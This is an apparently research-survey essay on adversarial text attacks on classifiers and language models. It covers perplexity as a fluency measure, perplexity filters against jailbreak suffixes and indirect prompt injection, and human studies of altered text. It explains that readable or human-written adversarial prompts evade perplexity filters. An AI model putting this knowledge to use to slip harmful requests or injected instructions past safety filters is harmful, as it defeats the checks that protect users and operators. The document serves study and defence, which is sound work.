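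Running the model once per word is slow for long texts. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, hide only the 20 words that gradients rank as most influential, one at a time. For each word, they measure how much the model's representation of the whole text changes, as one minus the cosine of the angle between the representations before and after hiding it. A small network then takes the pattern of these changes and the words' influence scores as input. Hiding five words gave over 98% of the performance of hiding fifty.

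The average shift was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to altered words being unusually sensitive, but hiding random words gave nearly the same ratio (1.88) as hiding words chosen by gradient (1.93). The whole text seems to have become less stable, as with "absolutely" in the altered review. Tuck and Verma tested only successful attacks, so the instability could come from the substitutions or from the text being near a decision boundary. Unaltered texts that the classifier gets wrong would be a useful control.

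Choosing the right words still helped detection. With gradient ranking, accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% across 18 combinations of attack, model and collection. The paper's headline figure of over 85% doesn't hold for five of these combinations, all involving BERT-Attack. Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. One trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

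### Confidence in large language models

Tuck and Verma's 2025 tests still used the small classifiers RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and none of the detection results above are about confidence in a large language model from 2025 or 2026. For such a model, a researcher could compute the probability of the answer or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The stopping-rule effect should carry over to the computed probability if the attack stops at the first wrong answer. The stated number is generated text, so it need not follow the computed probability. To find out whether either one gives a useful warning, an experiment would have to record both measures before and after each attack, and repeat the attack with a longer search.

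## Perplexity as a measure of fluency

A replacement word can be common and leave the victim model confident but still sound wrong in its sentence. To detect this, researchers use a separate language model to compute how predictable the altered text is. This score, called perplexity, is a standard measure of fluency in attack papers. It is most useful for comparing an altered text with its original. It is unreliable for judging a single text on its own, because length, repetition and even a missing full stop can change it more than a badly chosen word does.

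### One odd word in ten tokens or in a hundred

GPT-2, a 2019 model that several of the studies below use, predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Let pᵢ be the probability that it gives to the token that actually comes i-th. For a text of m tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m) / m]

If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token in a ten-token text, the text's perplexity is 10. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

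Suppose an attack swaps one word in a 10-token text with a perplexity of 10, and the token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. This 1,000-fold drop multiplies the perplexity by 1,000^(1/10), or about 2, raising it to about 20. In a 100-token text with the same starting perplexity, the same swap multiplies the perplexity by only 1,000^(1/100), raising it to about 10.7.

This calculation assumes that the later tokens keep their probabilities. In practice, a strange word often makes the next few words harder to predict. If the probabilities of the two tokens after the swap also fell, from 0.1 to 0.01 each, the perplexity of the ten-token text would rise to about 32.

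Perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, so one absurd word in a long text may raise it only slightly. The increase depends on the share of odd tokens. If one swap in ten tokens doubles the perplexity, ten such swaps in 100 tokens would also double it. Averaging therefore mostly helps attacks that change only a few words of a long text.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for a common class of language models. In their task, a model copies a string of 0s and 1s. If it can copy some endlessly extendable string with complete confidence, there must also be long strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity approaches zero, the best possible value. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on strings of 0s ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the model became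 very unlikely to copy the final 1, while the perplexity moved closer to that of an all-0 string. The theorem concerns a model's own mistakes rather than tampered text, but averaging across the string hides both.

### Scores from different language models

Perplexity is an average per token, and language models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same ten words the same total probability, 10^−10. If the first splits them into ten tokens, the perplexity is 10. If the second splits them into 15, the perplexity is 10^(10/15), or about 4.6, even though the text is equally probable under both models.

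*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexity computed with large language models cannot be compared across models, and instead proposes a version that uses n-grams, which are short runs of words.

Models also learn from different texts, so they assign high perplexity to different things. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) reports that mathematics usually had lower perplexity than the other collections in its tests with three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. But Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that mathematical expressions were among the causes of high perplexity in short prompts under GPT-2. The two papers also tested different texts, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone. Together, the results still rule out a general claim that mathematics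 has high perplexity under language models.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng et al., 2022) reports GPT-2 perplexity for 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or better. Most texts of under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000. Scores fell as the texts got longer and became relatively stable only above about 100 tokens. If perplexity measured quality, the scores should have been fairly similar across all these texts.

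Part of the reason is that a short text gives the model little context. In one example, a 17-token sentence about Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and a 10-token sentence about his wish for popularity had a perplexity of 187.9. Joined together, they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone. From these figures, the second sentence's perplexity works out to only about 40 when it follows the first. Its wording was the same, but the first sentence had already introduced Nero as the subject.

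Wang and colleagues also repeated the end of each text, which should make the writing worse.

| Change to the text | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 411.99 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.39 | 70.17% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.21 | 39.16% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.74 | 2.40% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

With ten repeated tokens, nearly every text became worse but had lower perplexity. With a single repeated token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, though Wang and colleagues count this as another case in which repetition lowers it. The average fell because a few texts had extremely high perplexity that dropped a lot.

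The standard deviation of perplexity for the unaltered texts was 3,546, almost nine times the average. Such a wide spread is a problem for any paper that reports average perplexity. If two researchers each drew 1,000 texts at random from such a collection, their averages would often differ by more than 100 points even without an attack. Medians, or averages of log perplexity, would vary much less from sample to sample.

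Removing the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690.2. (The starting average differs from the 411.99 above because Wang and colleagues selected the texts differently, which is another sign that these averages are unstable.) Few readers would think a sentence much worse without its full stop. The standard deviations are again several times the averages, so the figures don't show how much a typical sentence changed.

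### Repetitive text with the best score

A newer scoring model has the same weakness. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared methods for steering a language model towards a topic, such as carrots. They used another model, OLMo2-13B, to compute the perplexity of the output, and give five examples:

| Output | Perplexity |
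|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two very simple sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A statement about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The text with the best perplexity score was clearly not fluent, while the worst score went to a well-formed question that is short and uses "carrot" where few writers would.

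Across 48 combinations of model and steering method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and fluency was zero. A larger language model rated the fluency of each text as 0, 1 or 2, and matched the human rating exactly for 1,004 of 1,188 texts. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

Perplexity can still be informative when the correlation is zero, because rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. In these experiments, low perplexity could mean either fluent or repetitive text, and high perplexity could mean either nonsense or original writing. I expect a stronger relationship for substitution attacks, since they seldom make a text repeat itself.

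### Absolute scores and changes from the original

Some attack papers report the perplexity of the altered texts alone. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) does so with GPT-2, but it also warns against using the figures to judge whether an attack is imperceptible, and gives three sentences to show why:

- "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60.
- "This film is bad" has a perplexity of 237.38.
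- "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,044.97.

The sentence with the typo keeps the original meaning but has much higher perplexity than the sentence with "bad", which reverses it. Ranking attacks by perplexity would therefore put the one that reverses the meaning first.

Other papers report the change in perplexity from the original text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks on a classifier that detects machine-generated text.

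| Attack | Share of text changed | Average rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 4.71% | 37.85 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.79% | 36.15 |
| TextFooler | 6.26% | 46.89 |
| T-PGD | 38.01% | 181.31 |

The change in perplexity is more informative than the altered text's perplexity alone because the original and altered texts usually share their subject, style, punctuation and approximate length. A short review full of actors' names has a high perplexity both before and after the attack, and only the difference can be due to the replacements. But the change doesn't measure whether the meaning was preserved, since replacing "good" with "bad" still raises perplexity less than replacing it with "goodd".

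The change in perplexity also depends on how many words the attack replaced. T-PGD changed about eight times as much of the text as PWWS, but perplexity rose less than five times as much. Each odd token multiplies the perplexity, so equally odd replacements should have raised it more than eight times as much. Judging only from averages, T-PGD's individual replacements seem to fit better than PWWS's, and its perplexity rose more because it made more of them.

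A ratio of perplexities would be better than the difference that Li and colleagues report. Suppose two ten-token texts have perplexities of 20 and 200, and an attack makes one token in each text 1,000 times less probable. Both perplexities double, but the first rises by 20 and the second by 200. An attack could look ten times worse just because the researchers tested it on shorter or more unusual texts.

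BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their replacements from a language model, which can partly explain why their output has low perplexity. Using a language model is an advantage over using a thesaurus, but the resulting low perplexity is weak evidence that a reader would accept the sentence.

### Repairs and what they fix

The simplest remedy for dilution is to score short windows of text and report the highest perplexity. In the 100-token example, the ten-token window around the odd word has a perplexity of about 20, so the word is as easy to detect as it would be in a ten-token text. But longer texts contain more windows, and so more chances for a false alarm. If each window of a non-adversarial text has a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, a text of ten non-overlapping windows has an almost 10% chance of being flagged, assuming the windows are independent.

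*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, from a 2025 workshop, scores each token separately to find the adversarial part of a prompt. Single-token scores are noisy because ordinary writing contains many surprising tokens, such as names and numbers. As the title suggests, the method also uses the context.

Correcting for word frequency helps with rare but suitable words. Instead of the log probability of each word in context, one averages:

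log P(word in its context) − log P(word on its own)

Suppose a technical term and an everyday word each have a probability of one in a million in their context. If the technical term makes up one in ten million words of general text and the everyday word makes up one in 10,000, the technical term is ten times more likely than usual and the everyday word is 100 times less likely. Perplexity gives both the same penalty, but the corrected score identifies the everyday word as the bad fit. This would help writers who use specialist vocabulary, whom the frequency-based detector described earlier tends to flag. However, the correction also depends on a reference collection, which someone has to choose as the source of the word frequencies.

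Repetition calls for a measure of diversity. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, combine the two:

fluency-diversity rate = (share of distinct two-word phrases)² / ln(perplexity)

The paper compares two explanations of a credit decision, a repetitive list with a perplexity of 4.65 and connected prose with a perplexity of 15.10. Lower perplexity is better, so the list scores much better on perplexity alone. But only 62% of its two-word phrases were distinct, against 92% for the prose, so the prose scored higher on the combined measure (0.31 against 0.25).

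I think this repair solves the wrong problem for substitution attacks. When a review uses "film" twice and an attack changes one to "flick", the text becomes more diverse, so a diversity measure could reward exactly the swaps that sound odd. The repair doesn't fix dilution either, because the formula still contains the perplexity of the whole text.

Cedro and Martens also found that shuffling the sentences raised perplexity by 52% for the prose and 40% for the list, which suggests that sentence order matters more in the prose. Both versions of a text contain the same sentences, so differences in length and repetition largely cancel out. Comparing each altered text with its original has the same benefit in an attack paper. The filter on a chat service can't make this comparison because it receives only the incoming text.

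### Perplexity filters on prompts to chat models

Some attacks on chat models add a string of machine-generated gibberish to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. These strings have very high perplexity, so a service could in principle block them with a simple perplexity cut-off.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five chat models. They set each model's cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without gibberish. At most 1% of the prompts with a gibberish string passed the filter. By design, every plain harmful request also passed, so the filter detects strange wording and not harmful intent.

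They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. The next table gives the false positive rates for the whole prompt and for windows of ten tokens.

| Model | Whole prompt | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

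The whole-prompt filter flagged four times as large a share of the same instructions for Vicuna as for Falcon. A false positive rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the same rule sets the cut-off. The reference collection probably also contributes to the errors, because AdvBench requests resemble one another and a harmless instruction can easily have a higher perplexity than all of them.

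Jain and colleagues call dropping one in ten honest requests "untenable". They suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead, which seems sensible, since a false alarm then adds some computing time but the user still gets an answer.

Alon and Kamfonas used a broader mix of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of their machine-generated attacks had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were especially common for single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. The calculation gave no valid number for some one-word messages, such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue", presumably because there was no earlier token to predict from. These messages make sense as replies, so a filter should probably score them together with the preceding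 conversation.

Many of the non-adversarial prompts with the highest perplexity were short, while the gibberish attacks were long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. Its F2 score, which gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms, was 94.2%, compared with 83.3% for a perplexity cut-off of 400 and 87.2% for a cut-off of 1,000.

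These scores imply that the cut-off of 400 flagged about 270 of some 26,000 ordinary test prompts (1%), and the classifier at most two or three. The classifier did much better, but the test favours it. Only about 4% of the ordinary prompts came from people's conversations with a chat model, and most of the rest from training sets of questions and instructions. If all 270 false alarms had fallen on the conversations, the cut-off would have flagged about a quarter of them. The classifier has also learned the typical length of one kind of attack, and other kinds may differ in length.

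Fluent adversarial prompts can pass perplexity filters. All 23 human-written adversarial prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's test set got past even the improved classifier.

More recent results are similar. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter with Google's Gemini 1.5 against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model retrieves, such as an email. The filter worked on unreadable instructions but did poorly on readable ones. No single cut-off suited all the material, and code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many false positives. Filtering is harder here than in a chat window, because an assistant that reads someone's email and files will often encounter such material.

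No study from 2026 seems to have measured how often a perplexity filter flags honest prompts to a current chat model. A useful study would report the rate separately for code, short replies and each language, since a low overall rate could simply reflect that most test prompts were plain English.

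## Stricter limits on a synonym-substitution attack

Low perplexity and a high success rate don't show that an attack's altered texts should count as adversarial examples. In 2020, Morris and colleagues set out conditions for this and found that two well-known attacks often broke them. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits to enforce the conditions, its success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

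### Four constraints

They count an attack as successful only if the altered text fools the model and meets the constraints that the attack's purpose calls for. They sort these constraints into four kinds and illustrate each by spoiling Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a different way.

- **Meaning.** The altered text must mean the same as the original. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint. So did TextFooler when it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".
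- **Grammar.** The changes must not add errors, as in "Shall I compares thee". TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick".
- **Overlap.** The two texts must share most of their characters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" fails, although a patient reader can still work it out.
- **Non-suspicion.** The text must not look as if someone has altered it. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but which few reviewers would write.

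A substitution that keeps the meaning of a text usually keeps its correct label too. But if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label.

Few attackers need all four constraints. For example, someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal PDF can alter it visibly because the people downloading it want the content and don't mind the changes.

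### What judges and a grammar checker found

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving both meaning and grammar. Morris and colleagues tested it against BERT on IMDb, Yelp and short film reviews. They also tested the 2018 genetic attack against an LSTM. Ten crowd workers rated each example from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

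In earlier studies, researchers had often asked how *similar* the two passages were. Two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning, so this question favours substitution attacks. The new question is better, but on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same option, so the rating of any single example is rough.

The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 examples, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and errors like "a grates" from 20 to 294. TextFooler's part-of-speech filter probably lets these through because "compare" and "compares" are both verbs.

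The share of texts with new errors also depends on their length. It was 61.2% for TextFooler on Yelp reviews but 28.3% on film-review sentences, which have fewer words for the attack to change.

To test whether TextFooler's changes aroused suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed its altered film-review sentences with the originals and asked workers whether each sentence was real or computer-altered. The table shows the workers' answers.

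| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| Altered sentences | 430 | 570 |

The workers were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Although they had been told to look for alterations, they flagged only 57.0% of TextFooler's outputs (its suspiciousness), and they wrongly flagged 18.6% of the unaltered texts. When they said "altered" they were right 75.4% of the time, but as with the detectors, that share would be far lower if few of the texts were altered.

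### Setting limits from human ratings

TextFooler already limited changes in meaning, but its limits were too loose to ensure that readers would agree the meaning survived. The limits use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. TextFooler accepted a replacement word with a similarity of at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60°. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version, TFAdjusted, in three steps.

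1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the ratings they chose a minimum similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26°.
2. With that limit in place, they generated altered texts at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 examples at each level. Workers on average agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98, so the researchers chose that limit.
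3. They added LanguageTool, so that the attack rejects any change that introduces an error the tool can detect.

The sentence limit uses a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, while TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder. A similarity of 0.98 from one network can't be compared with a similarity from the other.

Each cell in the next table shows the figure for TextFooler first, then TFAdjusted. MNLI is a sentence-comparison task like SNLI, and the researchers did not collect ratings for either task.

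| Collection | Meaning rating | Texts with more grammar errors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 / 4.06 | 52.8% / 0% | 85.0% / 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 / 3.94 | 61.2% / 0% | 93.2% / 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 / 4.18 | 28.3% / 0% | 86.6% / 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 26.7% / 0% | 94.5% / 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 20.1% / 0% | 95.1% / 14.8% |

The zeros are guaranteed because the same checker was used as both filter and measure. The meaning ratings are better evidence because they come from people, and they rose on all three collections, although Yelp's stayed just under 4. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered film-review sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. If they wrongly flagged original sentences as often as before, they caught about 36% of the altered ones, down from 57%.

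However, the two versions of the attack did not succeed on the same texts. On film-review sentences, TFAdjusted succeeded about an eighth as often as TextFooler, presumably on the ones where BERT was easiest to fool. In one success, it changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", where TextFooler had replaced "bits" with "smithereens". BERT had classified the original with only 60.8% confidence, so a small change in wording was enough to fool it.

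The limits excluded TextFooler's change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which had switched BERT's prediction to positive with 99.8% confidence. Positive is arguably the right label for the new sentence, so an attack should get no credit for the switch. But the limits evidently also excluded a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

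TFAdjusted only swaps single words for very close neighbours, so its 10.6% success rate is a lower bound on how often rewording can fool BERT. A paraphrase that rearranges the sentence might also fool BERT without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues left such attacks for later work.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged four substitution attacks more harshly, estimating that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the meaning. Their estimate combines human ratings of individual swaps with a probability calculation. If the calculation requires every swap in a text to be acceptable, texts with more swaps will be less likely to pass. For example, if each of five independent swaps had a 50% chance of being acceptable, about 3% of texts would pass.

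### The limit on word similarity did most of the work

Morris and colleagues removed the three limits one at a time and ran the attack again. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| Limit removed | IMDb | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
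| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Without the word limit, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though it still had to meet the sentence limit of 0.98. A few bad swaps hardly change the embedding of a long review because the other words dilute their effect. One absurd word can pass a perplexity check for the same reason. The sentence limit was more effective on single film-review sentences, where each word has more weight.

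Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points everywhere. The check could still be useful by itself, because requiring a similarity of 0.9 leaves few candidates and may already remove most of those that would cause grammatical errors. LanguageTool also has trouble with the film-review sentences because they are in lower case, with the punctuation separated from the words.

Both similarity limits rely on trained embeddings, which can be wrong in the same way as the victim model. An attack that tries many candidates may therefore find texts that fool both the victim model and the similarity measure. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a 2020 paper on attacking the constraints themselves, notes that Morris and colleagues did not test for this. Their method offers some protection, since workers rated texts that the attack had produced at each sentence-similarity limit,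 but a stronger search could still find worse texts above the same limit.

### Success rates under different limits

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than earlier work had reported for the genetic attack. That could mean that TextFooler searches better or that it accepts worse replacements. To separate these explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, against BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences.

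| Limits | Search method | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser limits. Switching search methods changed the success rate by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while switching limits changed it by more than 80. The paper also gives two figures for TextFooler on these sentences, 86.6% and 91.1%, which differ by more than the search methods did under either set of limits.

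The difference between a 90% success rate in one paper and 60% in another may therefore come almost entirely from where each team set its similarity threshold. To compare attacks, researchers have to apply the same limits and measure success, or hold the success rate constant and measure the quality of the texts.

### Six attacks at equal strength

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, took the second approach. They required an adversarial example to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep the original label. They tuned six attacks until each had lowered a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then compared the texts. They attacked two LSTMs and a CNN, all older designs than BERT.

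Three of the attacks shift the word embeddings and then look up the nearest real words, which mostly produced word salad. The researchers first tried to measure fluency with a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it rated some of the word salad as very acceptable. So they switched to a language model's probability for the sentence, adjusted for length.

They then had crowd workers judge 50 examples from each of the three best attacks. The table covers Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. The attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy on these reviews from 96.8% to about 75%. HotFlip here swaps whole words. TYC is a 2019 attack that replaces words in order of their influence on the classifier.

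| Measure | Original | TextFooler | HotFlip | TYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the original (100 = identical) | – | 88.5 | 80.0 | 41.2 |
| Embedding similarity (100 = identical) | – | 84.1 | 38.1 | −7.6 |
| Change in fluency score | – | −2.9 | −7.8 | −20.7 |
| Answers: bad paraphrase | – | 19% | 81% | 91% |
| Answers: reads naturally | 72% | 74% | 48% | 28% |
| Answers: same sentiment as the original | 86% | 69% | 57% | 33% |
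| Answers: opposite sentiment | 6% | 21% | 27% | 33% |

Word overlap can be misleading. HotFlip kept most of the original words, yet people judged its texts to be bad paraphrases in 81% of their answers. Embedding similarity and the fluency score matched human judgments much better, at least for ranking these three attacks.

TextFooler's texts seemed as natural as the originals in Xu and colleagues' study, but Morris and colleagues' workers judged whether a computer had altered a text with 69.2% accuracy. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues asked how naturally a text reads, not whether a computer altered it. Their version of TextFooler also fooled the classifier on only about a quarter of the reviews, whereas Morris and colleagues' version succeeded on most of its texts and so had to include harder cases.

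Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. This fits TYC, where as many answers reported the opposite sentiment as the same one. It fits TextFooler less well, where 21% of answers reported the opposite sentiment, compared with 6% for unaltered reviews.

They also write that the attacks preserve less of the original sentiment as they get stronger. But for HotFlip, agreement with the original sentiment rose from 44% at the mildest setting to 57% at the strongest. The mildest setting allowed one swap per review, and a single swap that flips a clear restaurant review may well have replaced its only strong adjective. With 50 examples per setting, chance could also explain part of the difference.

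### Whether altered text must read naturally

Many papers include natural wording in their definition of an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the requirement to the original work on adversarial examples. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says that text with invalid words or broken syntax is unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily notice these errors.

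Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, dispute this for security research. Someone who posts abuse on a website wants to get past the filter and have the target understand the message, and neither goal requires the message to look unaltered. A reader may realize that odd spellings were meant to dodge a filter and still understand the abuse. On this view, researchers who insist on fluent text study attacks that hardly anyone carries out and neglect the ones that moderators deal with every day.

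Their experiments support the argument. Annotators rated how well altered toxic comments kept their abusive meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. BERT-Attack, which picks fluent replacements, scored 0.35 and TextFooler 0.87, while DeepWordBug's misspellings scored 1.03 or 1.45, depending on its setting. The more "natural" attacks were therefore less useful to an abusive sender.

Testing only natural attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. The frequency-guided detector FGWS flagged 86.0% of TextFooler's successful attacks on a classifier of hateful tweets but at most 12.5% of DeepWordBug's.

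Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally, and they rank fluency below preserving the message only when an attacker has to choose. Morris and colleagues make much the same allowance in their example of the illegal PDF. The two groups disagree mostly about which constraints should be the default.

Claims about ordinary language do need natural text. To show that BERT misreads film reviews when people choose different words, a researcher needs reviews that people might write. "Gargantuan character interaction" shows that BERT has a flaw, but it is weak evidence of how often the flaw would affect an honest reviewer. The high success rates of 2019 and 2020 encouraged people to draw the broader conclusion, but most of that success disappeared once the altered texts had to keep their meaning.

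Natural text can still contain mistakes. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defends using visible typos such as "takke" to test robustness, since real users type them. In the paper, three annotators judged whether altered film-review texts kept the original label and the meaning that supports it. The table shows the share that did, based on 50 successful attacks per cell.

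| Kind of change | 5% of words changed | 30% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| One typo per changed word | 100% | 100% |
| Different grammatical form of the same word | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym | 44% | 20% |
| Word suggested by a language model | 46% | 32% |

A grammar limit like LanguageTool's would reject many of the changes in the first two rows, even though they all kept the meaning. Grammar and meaning therefore need separate limits, and a grammar limit makes sense only if the writers in question rarely make errors.

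The 2019 survey allows unnatural text only for training a model to resist attacks, but such training has had modest results. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on film-review sentences plus either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from TFAdjusted. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, and TextFooler's examples slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that training on unrealistic text gave only limited protection against realistic attacks. But they count TextFooler and PWWS as realistic and DeepWordBug's misspellings as unrealistic, nearly the reverse of how Chen and colleagues see real attackers.

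## What 378 readers noticed

Whether an attack counts as realistic depends partly on how people read the altered texts, but the papers that introduced the attacks used very few human judges. TextFooler's output had two, BAE's three, CLARE's five and PWWS's six. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks. Readers mislabelled altered texts more often than unaltered ones and suspected that a computer had changed most of the altered texts. The survey's headline figures overstate the effect of the attacks, because readers also mislabelled and suspected some unaltered texts.

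### The questionnaire

The researchers ran the nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT classifiers of IMDb reviews, Yelp reviews and short film reviews. They drew 3,168 altered texts of at most 50 words from 25,283 successful attacks. To choose them, they grouped each attack's output into bands by the share of words changed, from under 5% up to 40%, and took up to 50 texts from each band.

They recruited 178 readers through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the other 200 through Prolific, a paid survey platform. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers. The questionnaire had three parts:

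1. Each reader saw five altered and five unaltered texts, mixed together, one at a time. For each text the reader chose a positive or negative label, said whether it respected grammar rules, rated how clear its meaning was, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Readers who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words they thought had changed.
2. Each reader saw four other altered texts and learned how many words the attack had changed in each. The reader had to pick exactly that many words.
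3. The same four texts appeared next to their originals. The reader said whether the alteration introduced grammar errors and how well it preserved the meaning.

In this survey, validity is the share of readers' labels that match the dataset's label. Suspiciousness is the share of altered texts that readers judged to be computer-altered, and detectability is the share of altered words that readers identified. Detectability measures what people notice, unlike the salience scores discussed earlier, which measure what the model relies on.

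*Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) lists 1,656 judgements of altered texts in the first part of the survey, between 88 and 233 per attack. The paper notes that for almost every text, only one reader judged whether a computer had altered it. The survey can therefore be used to compare attacks, but it can't show whether readers would agree about a particular text.

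### Readers also doubt unaltered text

| | Altered texts | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the dataset's label | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Readers judged the text computer-altered | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Average clarity (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues write that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, because some short reviews are ambivalent, some dataset labels are wrong, and some readers make mistakes. Only the difference, 16.92 percentage points, can be due to the attacks.

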